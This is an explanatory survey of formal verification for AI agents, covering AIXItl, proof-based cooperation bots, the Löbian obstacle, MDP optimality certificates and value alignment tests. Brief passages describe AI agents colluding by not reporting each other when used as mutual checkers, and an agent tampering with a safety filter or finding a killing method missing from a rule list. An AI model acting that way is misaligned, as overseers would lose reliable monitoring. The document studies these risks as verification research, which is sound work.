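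The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it considers possible, and plays the arm with the best worst case within that region. It begins with a small region, which makes it optimistic. If the average outcome from an arm falls too far outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are few of them. Regret grows roughly like the square root of T, and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors. The researchers had mostly proved a weaker bound of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to the square root.

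Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, or if the arms fill a general shape with flat sides. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is easy but learning is still hard. A specification that requires low regret on such problems has the same defect as perfect rationality, because a learner that meets it may exist, but probably no fast one does.

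These learners are very different from the neural networks in use today. In a comment quoted in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep learning, must vanish in the long run for some natural prior. But nobody yet knows how to describe that prior or how fast the regret vanishes, so a verifier has no such bound to check a trained network against.

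### Good beliefs for a reasoner who cannot deduce everything

Limited computation affects beliefs as well as actions. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as confident in a statement's consequences as in the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian who accepts the axioms is already certain of it. These laws set no useful standard for a reasoner who hasn't yet worked out the digit.

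*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard based on a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if a computer can work it out in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days of trading.

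Suppose a reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for every n. A trader can sell one share for each digit, collecting 50 cents and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The trader earns about 40 cents per share, and its total profit grows without limit, so the reasoner fails the test. To pass, the reasoner must set prices that approach 10 cents, assuming there is no efficient way to predict the digits.

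Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, so their shares never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the market deals with this by requiring each trader to stay within budget in every "propositionally consistent" world. Such a world is a way of labelling statements true or false that follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the standard, and prove that the probabilities of any such algorithm, called a logical inductor, become consistent in the limit. A logical inductor also learns many patterns in mathematics long before it can prove the individual cases. They call their algorithm impractical because it uses computing power inefficiently and may take a very long time to reach good probabilities. It also does not make decisions, even about what to reason about next.

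Changing the probabilities a reasoner assigns on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. A verifier therefore can't tell whether a reasoner meets the standard from a record of its past probabilities, however long, and would need a proof about the program that produces them.

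## Proofs about an agent's program

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, follows only programs that provably never overstate how well they will do. Hutter first considered running every program up to l bits long for at most t steps of computation per cycle and taking the action of the best one. But finding the best one requires calculating each program's expected reward in AIXI's mixture of environments, ξ, which no program can compute.

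Each program therefore outputs a claimed value, w, along with its action. This value should be no higher than the total reward the program can expect in ξ from then on. Any program could output a large number, so Hutter admits a program only if there is a proof, at most l_P bits long, that w never exceeds the true value in any cycle, after any history.

Such proofs are possible because the claims are allowed to be too low. A program can approach the optimal value from below by adding up the rewards it has found so far in more and more environments. If it stops after a fixed time, its total is a safe claim. With enough time, such claims come arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

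### How AIXItl chooses an action

The first three steps happen once, before the agent acts:

1. Write out every string of l_P bits and read each one as a proof in a fixed formal logic. Keep every program that one of these strings correctly proves never overstates its value.
2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If it has not answered within t steps, its claim for that cycle becomes 0.
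4. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far, including actions that other programs chose.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept and return to step 4.

Suppose there are three candidate programs. The first recommends the left lever and claims a value of 4, when its true value is 5. The second recommends the right lever and has a true value of 9, but it claims only 3 because it can't justify more. The third claims 8, but its true value is 2. If the logic proves only true statements, it can't prove that the third program's claim is within its true value, so AIXItl excludes that program. AIXItl then pulls the left lever, because the first program's claim of 4 is higher than the second's claim of 3.

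Hutter's optimality theorem covers any program that has at most l bits, produces its output within t steps, and has a proof of at most l_P bits that it never overestimates its own value. After every history, AIXItl's value estimate is at least as high as that program's. This follows almost immediately from the construction, since AIXItl uses the highest estimate from a set of programs that includes this one.

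The theorem compares claims, and a higher claim does not guarantee a higher reward. Suppose a program correctly claims 5 because its plan will earn 5 in total, all after the first cycle. In the second cycle it claims 0, which the test allows because 0 is an underestimate. A rival worth 1 claims 1, so AIXItl switches to it and earns 1 instead of 5. A stricter test would prevent this by also requiring each claim to be at most the program's expected next reward plus its expected next claim. AIXItl could then switch only to a program whose claim was at least as high, and with a fixed end date it would expect to earn at least what it had claimed.

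The setup takes time proportional to l_P² × 2^(l_P), and each cycle takes time proportional to 2^l × t. If l_P were 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, a computer checking a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Hutter suggested replacing the blind search with better theorem provers, and AI systems have since made proofs much easier to find.

AIXItl outdoes only programs that can justify their outputs, a limit that Hutter concedes and that faster search would not remove. The second candidate above was the best of the three, but it lost because too little could be proved about it. Hutter doubts that a program above a certain complexity could choose well without some form of justification, but accepts that the justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward. A trained neural network that acts well but has no such bound would have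 to claim a value of 0, so AIXItl would almost never follow it. There may also be programs that never overstate their value but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than l_P.

Another problem is that a program must be able to continue what other programs started. Hutter compares this to taking over a chess game from a different player, which is usually much harder than starting a new one.

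### Cooperation by proof

A program can also prove things about another program whose source code it can read. Suppose two programs read each other's code and then play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other).

The simplest program that uses this information is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate, and neither player would gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. But Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that even an irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes such a program defect against its near-copy. Running the opponent's code to see what it does also fails if the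 opponent does the same, because each simulation would start another and none would finish.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that choose their moves by looking for proofs about their opponents. One of these programs, FairBot, cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express facts about programs because a program can be coded as a number. If these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. No series of test games could establish this, because it holds for every possible opponent.

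Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, although mutual defection also seems consistent with their rule. His proof uses a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □X → X, where □X means "Peano arithmetic proves X", then it proves X.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps:

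- By the definition of FairBot, arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
- A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so arithmetic proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
- By Löb's theorem, arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
- Each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for, so both cooperate.

Unlike two CliqueBots, the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages, and they can even use somewhat different axioms.

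Löb's theorem is surprising because its assumption, □X → X, means only that X holds if it is provable. The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then X". Suppose L is provable. Arithmetic can then also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof, and combining this with L gives a proof of X. By the assumption □X → X, X holds. Arithmetic can carry out this argument, so it proves "if L is provable, then X". That sentence is L, so L is provable. Arithmetic can therefore prove that L is provable, and X follows.

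### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues think a good player should defect here. They argue that almost anything can count as a CooperateBot in some prisoner's dilemma, even a cold virus that "could" have mutated into something worse, and nobody thinks they should cooperate with the virus in return.

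PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds two proofs. The first, in Peano arithmetic, shows that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. The second shows that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for the second proof in a stronger system, which adds the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

PrudentBot needs the stronger system to verify that FairBot is a suitable partner. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Inconsistent axioms would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates, so establishing that FairBot finds no such proof requires assuming that the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

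The table gives the payoff to the program named in each row.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three in every column, but it is not the best program against all opponents. TrollBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so PrudentBot gets 1 against it while CooperateBot gets 2. Barasz and colleagues call programs defined by provability in this way modal agents. They show that for any two modal agents that behave differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Like the "buddy" environments that made Pareto optimality uninformative for AIXI,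 such opponents can reward almost any behaviour. Barasz and colleagues did not find a useful definition of optimality for modal agents, though they did not rule one out.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot would search forever against an opponent that defects, so a practical program needs a limit on proof length. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is a version of FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k symbols. Critch proved a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate if k is large enough.

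In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked results of this kind in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the formalisation's roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Even a limited search is impractical to run, so the researchers prove what the programs would do instead of running them. Readers who trust Lean and the logic library behind the work still need to check that ten definitions match their intended meanings.

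CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Two CupodBots defect against each other because Löb's theorem supplies a proof of defection, even though their rule sounds more generous than DupocBot's. Earlier researchers had left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere. This turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

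The formalisation leaves some outcomes open, because it can be hard to prove that a search has failed. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof, of up to k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Finding a proof would make the program cooperate, and the proved statement would then be false. If the logic is sound, no such proof exists, so the program defects. The statement "This program defects" is therefore true but has no proof of up to k symbols.

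When DupocBot meets a program that cooperates only because that program's own search failed, DupocBot must prove within k symbols that the search failed. If it could, arithmetic could prove in roughly n symbols that it contains no contradiction of up to n symbols, and nobody knows whether that is possible. PrudentBot avoided a similar difficulty by using stronger axioms, but for programs with a length limit, the only option is to raise the limit.

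*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes another Lean formalisation, covering nine programs and all 45 pairings between them. People first wrote the proofs by hand, and an AI system then re-proved 40 of the 45 outcomes on its own. Duclaux and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Berns that checks the original modal agents, which have no length limit.

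All these results assume that each program sees the code its opponent actually runs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can undetectably change what their programs do, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program on sample inputs does not solve this, because the program can behave differently on all other inputs. Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, proposes that AI agents unable to read each other's code all act through a wrapper that holds them to their stated commitments.

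A verifier sometimes wants to prevent cooperation. When developers use one AI agent to check another, both agents may better satisfy their own preferences by not reporting each other. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as a model of such collusion. In their experiments, cooperation increased as more of each program was visible to the other.

### The Löbian obstacle

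Löb's theorem also limits what an agent can prove about a successor. Suppose an agent opens a valve only after proving that opening it is safe, and wants to hand the job to a more intelligent agent that follows the same rule and uses the same logic. Soares and Fallenstein call the study of how to reason reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself Vingean reflection. The first agent can't predict which valves its successor will open, so it needs a general argument that the successor will open a valve only if the logic proves that opening it is safe, and that opening it will therefore be safe.

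An agent that concludes a valve is safe to open because its logic proves so relies on the statement □X → X, where X is "opening this valve is safe" and □X means "the logic proves X". By Löb's theorem, the logic proves this statement only for valves that it already proves safe. If it proved □X → X for every X, it would prove every X, including false ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, now known as the Löbian obstacle, in 2013.

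The two FairBots avoid the obstacle because their rule is to cooperate whenever they find the right proof, which makes □X → X true. This reasoning does not extend to the safety of a valve, because proving that a valve is safe does not make it safe.

The obstacle also applies to assistants and to an agent's own later reasoning. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes an agent that knows its assistant reasons correctly in the same logic. When the assistant reports that it has proved something, the agent still cannot act on the report. The agent could check the proof if the assistant sent it, but an agent that approves a successor has to accept proofs that nobody has found yet.

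A length limit removes the obstacle in principle. For a given valve, the agent can check every proof of up to k symbols. It either finds one showing that the valve is safe or finds none, in which case the successor will leave the valve shut. But this exhaustive search is as infeasible as AIXItl's setup.

Researchers have tried several other solutions to this problem. The agent can build a successor with a weaker logic, which it can prove sound, but that successor can approve only successors with still weaker logics. Weaver proposed adding to arithmetic a notion of what one may assert. The resulting systems effectively verify their own soundness, provided their arithmetical claims are true. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) argues that the solutions Weaver, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered all restrict what the agent or its successors can do. *Löb-Safe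 Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once they allow self-referring sentences, and offers two logics that do not.

Another approach does not require proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities, but he did not show that an agent could trust its successor on that basis. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results of this kind for updateless decision theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version when given the chance.

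Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, then for every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves identically without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

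Their main theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, which creates a new difficulty. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which one it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing if the choices differ. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it presses red. Two such choices earn only $5, so the agent would have a reason to rewrite itself.

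The theorem therefore assumes that the agent expects no such coordination failures and that each self-modification changes only one later response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent can judge how valuable its best later action will be without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They describe their results as preliminary, and a realistic version of the theorem would need a better account of beliefs under limited computation.

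### What undecidability rules out

Jilk proves that no automated procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it always obeys a given set of rules, where the rules divide all histories into good and bad ones. The result applies to any rules that some possible agents always obey and others don't. It follows from Henry Rice's 1953 theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

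No program can decide for every agent whether it always follows the rules. For any program Q, we can build an agent that runs one step of Q in each cycle, does something harmless while Q is running, and breaks a rule if Q stops. This agent always follows the rules exactly when Q runs forever. A program that could judge every agent could therefore also determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

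Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer about all programs. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as an agent that never does anything, and checkers that sometimes answer "unknown". Developers can restrict themselves to programs that such a checker can handle. AIXItl, for example, accepts a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overstates its value. It therefore rejects some good programs for which it finds no proof, but if its logic is sound, it never accepts one that overstates its value.

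Jilk stresses that proofs by hand still take a lot of work. Developers must revisit the proof whenever they change the code, and if the agent learns, the proof must cover everything it might learn from any history. Jilk suggests a separate filter that checks each proposed action and replaces any that breaks the rules. Developers could verify the filter once and keep it while the agent changes. But the rules would have to forbid the agent from tampering with the filter and limit which successors the agent may build, and no program can decide in general whether a successor will follow the rules.

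### Intentions, actions and consequences

A successful proof may also be about the wrong part of the system. Jilk distinguishes between an agent's intention, its action and the consequence. For the battery robot, the intention is the choice to work or recharge, the action is the signal to the motors, and the consequence is what happens to the battery. The earlier proof of optimality concerned a table of choices, and it assumed that the robot can tell whether its battery is low and that choosing "recharge" recharges the battery.

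Jilk gives an extreme example of a proof about intentions. Developers build a component that always outputs "choose a good action" and prove that it does, but the rest of the system can still do anything. Michael Fisher and colleagues proposed a more serious design in 2013, in which a logical component makes the high-level decisions and other software handles perception and movement. Developers can verify the logical component, but Jilk objects that this leaves out the hardest part, how the component's symbols relate to the world.

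To specify the rule "never kill a human", developers could list methods of killing, but the list would never be complete, and an agent with something to gain could find a method not on it. They could instead forbid the agent to cause a death, but they would then have to define "cause".

A proof about an agent's actions covers everything up to the signals that leave the computer. Proving something about the consequences of those actions also requires a model of physics and, where people are involved, of psychology. Jilk concludes that nobody can prove that a general AI will have good effects, and that researchers should stop using words like "guarantee" and "ensure" about it. This is a fair objection to unconditional promises, but a verification theorem is conditional on its assumptions φ. However, the more consequences the theorem covers, the more φ must assume about the world, and the more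 likely those assumptions are to be false.

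## Computed checks of optimality in finite models

Finding a proof about an agent's program usually takes ingenuity. But when the agent's world is a finite MDP, a computer can produce the evidence by routine calculation, and a much simpler program can check it.

The evidence is a certificate with one number, W(s), for each state s. The numbers pass if, for every state s and every action a,

W(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) W(s′)

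These are the Bellman inequalities. Numbers that pass are upper limits on the value of every policy, for the same reason that V is.

For the battery robot, checking a pair of claimed values takes four sums:

| Claimed values (high, low) | Work when high | Rest when high | Work when low | Recharge when low | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 10 | 11 | 9.9 | 10 | 9.9 | pass |
| 12, 11 | 11.9 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | pass |
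| 11, 9.5 | 10.55 | 9.9 | 9.55 | 9.9 | fail |
| 100, 10 | 11 | 90 | 10 | 90 | fail |

The first pair proves that always working is optimal, because no policy can earn more than 11 from high or 10 from low, and always working earns those amounts. The second pair is looser and proves only that always working earns at most 1 less than the optimum. The third pair fails because 9.5 is too low. The fourth pair also fails, even though both numbers are true upper limits, because the inflated 100 makes recharging appear to be worth 90. A failed check therefore doesn't show that the claimed limits are false.

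This method also scales much better than comparing policies. With 100 states and two actions in each, it takes 200 sums instead of a table with 2^100 rows.

### Certificates from a model checker

Engineers analyse larger MDPs with model checkers, programs that check whether a model has a given property. They often use them to compute the highest or lowest probability of reaching some set of states, such as the unsafe ones, or the expected cost of reaching a goal. But a model checker is itself a complicated program, and it can contain bugs, use an unsound algorithm, make rounding errors or rely on a faulty library.

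*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) presents certificates for these questions, so that users don't have to trust the model checker. The certificates work for every finite MDP, whereas earlier proposals covered only some kinds of bound or model.

These problems need extra care because they have no discounting. Suppose a robot on a riverbank can wait or try to cross. Crossing succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck forever, so its best chance of reaching the other side is 0.5. The check for an upper limit u works as before, requiring u to be at least the value given by each action. Waiting leaves the robot where it was, so it gives u again, and crossing gives 0.5. Any u from 0.5 to 1 therefore passes and is a true upper limit.

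Lower limits are harder to check, because a false claim can pass the obvious test, which is that some action must be worth at least the claimed amount. For example, the claim that the robot can certainly cross passes because waiting leaves the robot on the bank, where its chance of crossing is 1 according to the same claim. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting would be worth only 0.9 and the claim would fail.

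Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this circularity by adding a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. A finite number is an upper bound on the number of steps to the target along some possible path that uses only actions supporting the claimed probability. Every non-target state whose claimed probability is above zero must have a finite number. If the bank's claimed probability is 1, only waiting supports it, so the bank's number would have to be at least one more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number. If the claimed probability is 0.5, crossing supports it too, and the bank gets the number 1.

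Expected costs have a similar problem. Suppose a robot tries a door once a minute and gets through half the time. Its expected time in minutes, v, satisfies v = 1 + 0.5v. The correct value is 2, but infinity also satisfies the equation. Infinity is sometimes the right answer, because Chatterjee and colleagues assign infinite cost to a run that never reaches the target. A certificate for an infinite value must therefore include a second kind of ranking function, which shows that the agent might never reach the target.

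### The verified checker and the benchmarks

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant similar to Lean, that any certificate that meets their conditions gives true bounds. They then used Isabelle to generate a checker from the verified definitions. The checker uses exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors.

They also changed the model checker Storm to produce certificates in two ways. Policy iteration, which repeatedly improves a policy, can use exact fractions, and its final values serve as the certificate. Interval iteration is an approximate method that raises a lower estimate and reduces an upper one until they nearly meet. It normally uses rounded decimals, and a tiny rounding error can break an inequality, so the standard version produced many invalid certificates. It helped to always round in the safe direction and to mix a little of the old estimate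 into each new one. While writing the new Storm code, the researchers also found bugs in it by checking the certificates.

The researchers tested eight versions of these methods, allowing each run 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. At least one of exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration solved 396 of 447 problems (89%) with a valid certificate. (The paper describes two collections of 366 and 71 problems, which add up to 437, not 447.) The standard collection included only models that Storm could build within five minutes, so the success rate would probably be lower across all the models engineers might want to check.

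With policy iteration, producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as solving the problem without one, and with interval iteration it took 1.5 to 4 times as long. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time and caused some additional problems to exceed the limits. Most models with up to 100,000 states took less than a minute to certify, while those with more than 10 million usually ran out of time. The verified checker usually needed less than 30 seconds for a million states, much of it spent reading the file.

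These limits matter because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states, and 24 give about 17 million, more than Storm could usually certify. A black-and-white image of 1,000 pixels has 2^1000 possible values. *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Hyland, 2026) says the two main obstacles to model checking are this growth and the difficulty of specifying what it means for a system to be correct.

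A certificate also covers only the MDP that comes with it. Nobody has verified the part of Storm that builds the MDP from an engineer's description, or the code that reads the MDP into the checker. A mistake in the description itself would be harder to find. If working on a low battery destroyed the real battery after a month, and the description left this out, the pair (11, 10) would still pass all four checks.

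### Several objectives at once

A verifier may want an agent to be both effective and safe. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) provides certificates for such combined requirements. One example query is whether a policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while keeping the probability of an error to at most 0.2.

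Suppose a robot has two routes. The fast one reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and causes an error on the way with probability 0.3. The slow one reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and causes an error with probability 0.05. Neither route meets both requirements, but the robot could also choose between them at random, so a verifier has to rule out infinitely many mixtures.

A single weight, 0.6, is enough to prove that no policy meets both requirements. If a route's score is its probability of success minus 0.6 times its probability of error, both routes score 0.77, and so does every mixture of them. A policy that met both requirements would score at least 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.78. If the owner allowed errors with probability up to 0.22, taking the fast route two-thirds of the time would meet both requirements, although neither route would do so alone.

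Baier and colleagues derive their certificates from Farkas' lemma, which implies that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, weights like the 0.6 above can prove it. When a suitable policy exists, the certificate instead describes how often the policy takes each action in each state, and one can construct the policy from it. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the approach to rules about endless runs, such as a rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

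### Several agents with their own goals

An MDP has one agent, and everyone else is part of the environment. Requiring the agent to succeed whatever the others do is cautious but can be far too strict. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose best strategy would be to stay locked in the garage, because its designers assume that all other drivers might conspire to kill its passenger.

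Rational verification instead assumes that the other agents pursue goals of their own. The verifier writes down each agent's goal and considers only Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing its strategy alone. Hyland describes two main questions:

- E-Nash: does the property hold in at least one equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does it hold in every equilibrium?

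Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and each wants to get past. They pass if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and otherwise they collide. Ordinary model checking would find a possible collision, because the model allows the robots to make different choices. If each robot follows a fixed strategy, there are two equilibria, one where both keep right and one where both keep left. "The robots never collide" therefore holds in both equilibria, while "both keep right" holds in only one.

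The answer depends on which strategies the verifier allows. If the robots may randomise, there is a third equilibrium in which each picks a side by coin toss and they collide half the time. A property also holds in every equilibrium when there are none, so the verifier should first check that at least one exists.

Rational verification can require an extremely large amount of computation. Verifiers usually write properties in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The memory needed to check such a property for a single system grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When the agents' goals are also formulas in this logic, Hyland reports that both equilibrium questions are 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case time grows roughly like 2^(2^n) for a problem of size n. If the number of steps were exactly 2^(2^n), a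 problem of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and one of size 6 would take about 18 billion billion.

Restricting the goals and properties makes the problem much easier. For example, E-Nash is NP-complete if each agent cares only about its long-run average reward and the property has the form "if these things keep happening, those things keep happening too". This is still hard in the worst case.

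*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) studies how to check strategies that have already been proposed for games that involve chance and last a limited number of steps. It compares Nash equilibrium with subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. The difference resembles the one between a policy that is best from a particular starting state and one that is best from every state. Although subgame-perfect equilibrium is the stricter condition, a computer can split the check for it into parts and work on them in parallel, while checking a Nash equilibrium includes steps that it has to do in order.

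The assumption of equilibrium is part of φ, and it may be false. A property that holds in every equilibrium offers little protection if the deployed agents are still learning, and some of the reinforcement learners that Bell and colleagues studied never settle on a policy. Hyland calls perfect rationality a useful idealisation, but one that is often intractable and describes real agents poorly. The second half of the thesis develops models of agents whose thinking uses resources.

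### A machine-checked theorem about utility

All these checks take the agents' goals as given, often as rewards or utilities to maximise. The usual justification for utilities is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises in Lean. The formal version states that suitable utilities exist and are essentially unique.

The printed axioms contain a mistake that makes the first part nearly empty. Under the usual continuity axiom, if an agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r must be better than q. Li's version assumes only that p is at least as good as q, q is at least as good as r, and p is strictly better than r, so q can be p itself. For someone who prefers an apple to an orange, the axiom then requires some gamble between the two to be better than getting the apple for sure. But the other axioms imply that the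 apple is better than any such gamble.

Only agents that are indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy the axioms as Li states them, and a utility of zero for every outcome represents those agents. The original theorem is not in doubt, and the argument for uniqueness doesn't need the continuity axiom. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms as written, even if they aren't the ones the author meant to write.

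Li also claims much more for AI alignment, including "mathematically rigorous safety guarantees" for systems that learn rewards from people's choices. The printed code does not support these claims:

- The safety rule requires that, for any lottery with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery the AI considers at least as good. Every lottery is at least as good as itself, so the rule excludes nothing.
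- The rule for deferring to people is backwards. If people prefer tea to coffee, then tea beats everything that coffee beats, and the rule concludes that the AI must rank coffee at least as high as tea.
- The main result about learned rewards is an axiom that Li declares without proof. It says only that the resulting preferences are complete and transitive, which is true of any preferences based on comparing expected utilities, whether or not they match what people want.
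- The function that should construct utilities from preferences is a placeholder that returns zero for every outcome.

In the explanations, Li acknowledges the unproved axiom and the placeholder. But even a correct version of the theorem would show only that an agent's preferences are consistent, and an agent that consistently preferred catastrophes could satisfy every axiom.

Li and two co-authors took more care over assumptions when they formalised related results about utility in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026). They use a Lean command that lists every axiom a proof depends on, so that readers can distinguish a theorem's stated conditions from assumptions declared elsewhere. The command would flag a proof that relied on the unproved claim about learned rewards, but not the faulty continuity condition, because that condition is part of the definition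 of a preference relation. A reader could find that mistake by testing the condition on a simple example, such as an apple and an orange.

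## Testing an agent's values with a few questions

To check a certificate of optimality, a verifier needs the model and the agent's policy written out in full. Someone buying a finished robot may have no access to the policy and no time to check every state. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) studied whether a short test could be enough. They wanted the tester to work out one set of questions in advance and use it on any robot.

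A robot is epsilon-aligned if its policy is epsilon-optimal under the human's reward function, and exactly aligned if epsilon is zero. The test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function. A few facts about the robot's rewards are then enough to predict how it will act in every state, including states that the questions don't mention.

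### From rewards to inequalities

An aligned robot doesn't need the same rewards as the human, since rescaling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The tester therefore has to find all the reward functions that would make a rational robot behave well.

A test can start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is too broad for a test. If a robot gets zero reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal for it, including the human's preferred one, and the robot may follow any of them. The tester has to require that every policy optimal for the robot is also optimal for the human.

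For the battery robot, let a be its reward for working when the battery is high and b its reward for working when the battery is low. Everything else is as before, and the human's own rewards are the original (2, 1), so she wants it always to work. A robot that does so collects 10b from low and a + 9b from high. Now compare this with departing from the policy once:

- When the battery is high, resting once and then always working is worth 0.9(a + 9b). Working at once is better if 0.1a + 0.9b is positive.
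- When the battery is low, recharging once and then always working is also worth 0.9(a + 9b). Working at once is better if 1.9b − 0.9a is positive.

If both expressions are positive, always working is the robot's only optimal policy.

| Robot's rewards (a, b) | 0.1a + 0.9b | 1.9b − 0.9a | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | pass |
| 200, 100 | 110 | 10 | pass |
| −5, 1 | 0.4 | 6.4 | pass |
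| 3, 1 | 1.2 | −0.8 | fail |
| 19, 9 | 10 | 0 | fail |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | fail |

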